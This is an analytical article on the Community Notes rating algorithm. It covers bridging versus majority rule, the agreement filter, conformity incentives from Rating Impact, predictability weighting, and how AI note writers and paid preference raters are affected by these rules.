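| Helpful ratings in the larger camp | 100% | 80% |
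| Helpful ratings in the smaller camp | 30% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 86% | 80% |
| Status under the majority rule | Helpful | Needs more ratings |
| i_n | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Status under bridging | Needs more ratings | Helpful |

In this example, i_n depends on the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, so the size of each camp doesn't affect it. The switch also changes the label raters are judged against. Members of the smaller camp who rejected the one-sided note contradicted its outcome under the majority rule, but under bridging the note has no outcome, so their ratings count neither for nor against them.

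The penalty on i_n makes it harder for a note with few ratings to reach the threshold. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. To reach the threshold, a note with ten ratings needs an average of 0.76 after correction for leniency and viewpoint, while a note with 100 needs only 0.44.

### The agreement filter

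The algorithm also filters raters. The 2022 version first fits the model to everyone who has made at least ten ratings and gives each note a provisional label. It then drops raters who matched those labels less than 66% of the time and refits the model without them.

A rating counts toward this score only if the note has a provisional label of helpful or not helpful, and the rating was among the note's first five and came less than 48 hours after the note. Notes get no label before their fifth rating, and the program publishes ratings only after 48 hours, so raters cannot raise their scores by copying the result. Raters who also write notes must meet two further conditions based on how others rated those notes. Together, the filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

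Chance probably explains some of the exclusions, because a single qualifying rating was enough to decide whether a rater was excluded. A rater who matches 80% of labels in the long run fails the test 20% of the time with one qualifying rating and 36% of the time with two.

The procedure resembles one round of the Dawid-Skene model but uses a cutoff instead of weights. It is circular in the same way, because raters it later filters out help set the labels.

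A later version of the rules, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, keeps the 66% cutoff but changes the score to

(s − 10h)/t,

where t is the number of qualifying ratings and s the number that matched. The penalty h counts the times a rater marked a note as helpful that others clearly identified as harassment or abuse. One such rating lowers the score of someone with 27 matches out of 30 from 0.90 to 0.57, which is below the cutoff. For notes written since May 18, 2022, any rating that precedes the first label can qualify, not only the first five.

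### From majority rule to bridging

The bridging algorithm replaced the majority rule on February 28, 2022. Contributors learned from a banner in the rating interface that a label now required agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed, which gave them a reason to rate differently.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. After filtering, the first period had 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters, and the second had 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters. The paper's total of 4,367 contributors is the sum of the two groups, so it counts people who were active in both periods twice. The paper fits the bridging model to both periods. Both raters' and notes' viewpoints split less clearly into two clusters after the switch. Average leniency and average i_n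 did not change significantly.

They also built a network of who rated whom. A link is positive if one contributor mostly rated another's notes helpful, and negative if mostly unhelpful. Antagonism is the share of negative links. Alignment measures how neatly the network divides into two camps, with positive links inside each camp and negative links between them. It is 0 if the division is no neater than in a network with randomly shuffled signs, and 1 if it is perfect.

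| | Before | After | After, only contributors from the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Antagonism | 0.320 | 0.390 | 0.446 |

Contributors rated each other more harshly, but the harsh ratings followed camp lines less closely. The last column shows that newcomers do not explain the change, but people leaving could still have contributed, because the comparison is still with the whole first network. Bertani and colleagues also report narrow margins of error for alignment, about 0.001 either way, but these reflect only the randomness of the shuffled networks, not how much alignment would vary with a different sample of raters.

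To find out whether the notes improved, the researchers had outsiders judge 80 notes from each period, with ten people per note. The average score (the percentage of "helpful" answers minus the percentage of "not helpful" ones) rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). With so few notes, a true difference of this size would reach significance only about a third of the time, so the test can't rule out an improvement. Because the researchers drew the notes without regard to their status, the result concerns what people wrote and provides little evidence about which notes the algorithm selected.

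Wojcik and colleagues tested selection more directly by surveying Twitter users. In the first survey, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the majority rule reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans rated the bridging algorithm's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. But Twitter had used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. In a later survey with new notes, some of them below the publication threshold, the reduction in agreement was 26%. That survey did not include notes chosen by the majority rule for comparison.

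### Rating Impact

The second change gave raters a stake in the status of the notes they rated. In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only once it reached five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note later reaches. According to the rules quoted by Social Media Today, it falls when the rating is the opposite of that status.

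Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that the rule made dissenters conform. They ran the program's code week by week on the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the results before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center.

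To separate changes in behavior from the arrival of newcomers, they followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after October 1. Among them, the rank correlation between ratings and f_u · f_n, the match between the viewpoints of rater and note, fell from 0.792 to 0.525.

The share of posts with a published note rose from 6.1% to 12.6% for controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% for other topics. The difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, was 8.8 percentage points in the first twelve weeks (95% interval 1.5 to 16.1) and 11.9 points in weeks 13 to 26 (3.1 to 20.6). Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, by 7.5 points relative to everyone else.

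The program relaxed its standard for helpfulness at about the same time, which is why both shares rose. Alimohammadi and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it could also explain the gap. Lowering a threshold lets more notes through where many were just below it, and notes on uncontroversial topics are more likely to be close to agreement across camps. Twitter was also admitting more contributors and showing notes to more people that fall. The study's main topic classifier assigned no topic to 64% of notes, so the estimates cover a minority of the data.

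The timing is a more serious problem for the evidence about individual raters. The September rule applied only to new contributors. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes a post from December 21, 2022, in which the program extended the requirement to existing contributors. The correlation among the 1,202 raters covers August 2022 to January 1, 2023. For most of that time, raters who had joined before September could write notes regardless of their Rating Impact.

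A second comparison has the same difficulty. Between October and January, established raters moved toward the majority side by 0.049 on the viewpoint scale, while new raters hardly moved. Perhaps the new raters conformed from their first day, which would leave no shift to measure. But most of the established raters did not yet have writing rights to lose when they moved, so they may have anticipated the rule, cared about the score itself, or changed for some other reason.

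### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues also explain how such a rule could distort ratings. In their model, a contributor has a private opinion r* of a note and expects the platform to settle on an outcome m. Reporting something other than r* has a cost, and so does contradicting the outcome. With quadratic costs, the best report is a weighted average:

report = ρ · r* + (1 − ρ) · m.

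The weight ρ is 1 for a fully honest rater. The model assumes ρ is lower for more controversial notes, where raters have more to fear from being on the wrong side.

Suppose one camp privately rates a note 0.9, the other rates it 0.1, and everybody expects it to end up as helpful (m = 1). If ρ is 0.5, the camps report 0.95 and 0.55. The gap between their ratings halves, although nobody has changed their mind. With μ + i_u = 0.3 as before, i_n rises from 0.20 to 0.45, and the note crosses the threshold because raters expected it to.

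The researchers prove that when raters conform, the estimated helpfulness of at least one note stays wrong no matter how many raters and notes there are. Some moderate members of the minority also end up on the majority side of the scale, so the minority looks smaller than it is. These results describe what conformity would do but don't show that raters conformed.

Rating Impact rewards agreement with the bridging outcome, though the paper often describes conformity as drifting toward the majority. Members of the larger camp can also lose points if they support a note that the smaller camp rejects. The incentive favors the majority only to the extent that raters expect its view to prevail.

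### Less polarization or more conformity

The two papers cover different rule changes, but both describe raters becoming less divided on the viewpoint scale and their ratings splitting less by camp. Bertani and colleagues present this as a decrease in polarization, while Alimohammadi and colleagues present it as a loss of independent judgment.

| Observation | If raters became less partisan | If raters conformed |
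|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint predicts ratings less well | They judge sources and wording more on their merits | They report the outcome they expect |
| The minority side shrinks | Some of its members moved toward the center | Some of its members hide their dissent |
| Minority raters avoid controversial notes | No obvious reason to expect this | They avoid notes that could cost them points |
| Negative ratings become more common | Contributors also criticize their own side | "Not helpful" may be an easy way to earn points |

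The last explanation comes from Bertani and colleagues, who point out that a rater can justify a negative rating with one obvious flaw but has to check the sources to justify a positive rating. But their data end in September 2022, the month Rating Impact began, so Rating Impact can explain little of the increase they measured.

The shift away from controversial notes is the best evidence for conformity, because a more open-minded rater has no reason to avoid them, but it is weak evidence because other things also changed that fall. There is good evidence that ratings became less partisan in both periods. It is unknown whether the raters' opinions did too, since the model uses only the ratings they submit. The program could test this by collecting some ratings that it promises not to score. If the same people were more partisan in those ratings, it would mean they were conforming in the scored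 ones.

### Weighting raters by predictability

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to stop scoring raters by agreement. Their method fits the usual model and computes each rater's average squared prediction error,

σ_u² = average of (actual rating − predicted rating)².

It then refits the model, weighting each rater's ratings by 1/σ_u². Because the prediction accounts for the rater's leniency and viewpoint, someone who always disagrees with the majority in the same way can keep their influence.

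On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method predicted the following week's ratings better than the standard model. The median error was 28% lower, but the mean error was only 5.7% lower, so most of the gain came from ratings that the standard model already predicted fairly well, and the large errors shrank much less. The test did not measure whether the method selects more accurate notes.

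Predictability and agreement can differ as signs of reliability. Suppose, for example, that half of all notes are good and half are bad, the final labels are correct, and each camp wrote half of the good notes and half of the bad ones. A typical rater is 50 percentage points more likely to approve of a good note than a bad one. The model has learned this difference, as well as each rater's leniency and viewpoint.

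| Rater | Matches with the final label | Average squared error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: approves 80% of good notes and 30% of bad ones | 75% | 0.185 | 5.4 |
| Marks every note as helpful | 50% | 0.0625 | 16 |
| Approves all notes from one camp and no others | 50% | 0.0625 | 16 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 0.3125 | 3.2 |

The two raters who ignore quality get three times the weight of the careful one. They are easier to predict because their answers vary only with factors included in the model, whereas the careful rater sometimes makes mistakes. Even the random rater gets more than half of the careful rater's weight. The 66% agreement filter would keep only the careful rater. Fleisig and colleagues found that some real spammers give nearly the same answer every time, so this weakness could matter in practice.

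Agreement is a worse measure of raters when the labels are related to viewpoint. Suppose 20% of the notes labeled "helpful" and 80% of those labeled "not helpful" come from the rater's own camp, and the rest come from the other. The rater approves all good notes and half of bad notes from their own camp, but 60% of good notes and 10% of bad notes from the other. They match 63% of the labels and fail the filter. A rater from the opposite camp who favors their own camp to the same degree matches 87%. Weighting by predictability keeps both raters, with weights of 4.9 and 11.8 respectively.

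Weighting raters by predictability thus protects consistent dissenters, as the researchers intended, but predictability doesn't show that a rater pays attention. Like Raykar and colleagues' joint classifier, this weighting also undervalues a rater who notices something the model can't capture. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness, but only if everyone reports honestly and every rating reflects the note's quality plus random noise. Someone who marks every note as helpful violates the second condition. The researchers leave open how raters would respond to the new rule. Raters could gain influence under it by voting strictly by camp, which bridging was meant to discourage.

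### Simulated bias and later rules

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the program's code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows which notes are truly helpful in real data. Even with honest raters, the algorithm left many helpful notes unpublished. It also published more unhelpful ones when notes were polarized or when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side. The agreement filter worked as long as unreliable raters were rare. Once there were enough of them to shift the provisional labels, their ratings agreed with those labels and the filter no longer caught them.

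X has continued to change the rules. Laprevotte reports that a note now also needs a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and that its status becomes permanent two weeks after it is written. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main algorithm has evaluated them. About 9% of notes are published.

Laprevotte proposes another rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. If X adopted it, raters who had approved those notes would get credit for ratings that currently earn them none.

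### Training AI to write notes

The ratings now also shape AI models. Since September 2025, outside developers and X have run AI systems that propose notes, but people still rate the notes. The largest of these systems, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

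One of its two language models is a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on past ratings and note outcomes picks the best. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A new rule about whose ratings count could therefore change what the models learn and, through the quotas, how many notes they publish.

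Agreement also affects who can have an AI draft a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature in which a language model drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. Only contributors with a strong record of helpful notes can start such a note.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a method closer to RLHF. A model would simulate how contributors with different viewpoints would rate a draft, compute the expected i_n, and use it as the reward for training. The viewpoint scale and the filter would then be part of the learned objective.

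### Paid raters of AI responses

People paid to compare AI responses probably have the same incentive to conform. A rater who has to agree with researchers or colleagues to keep the job has at least as much reason to guess the expected answer as a volunteer who wants to write notes. But paid raters have less information to guess from, mostly the guidelines and whatever feedback they receive, while Community Notes contributors can study past outcomes and the code. Paid raters also usually judge the pairs they are assigned, so it is harder for them to avoid controversial ones.

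Bridging itself would be harder to transfer to preference data. It needs several ratings of each item from people with long rating histories, and most preference datasets have only one rating per item. A single scale of viewpoints fitted Birdwatch well, since adding a second barely reduced the prediction error, but people who compare AI responses may differ about length, format and tone all at once.

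With enough data, bridging could change the learned reward. In the earlier example, the larger group of raters prefers response A with probability 0.7 and the smaller group with probability 0.2, so weighting all raters equally gives a tie. If the groups are at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale, bridging uses the midpoint of the two probabilities, 0.45, which favors B by a reward gap of 0.20. If the developer then scored raters by their agreement with that outcome, the smaller group would agree 80% of the time and the larger group 30%.
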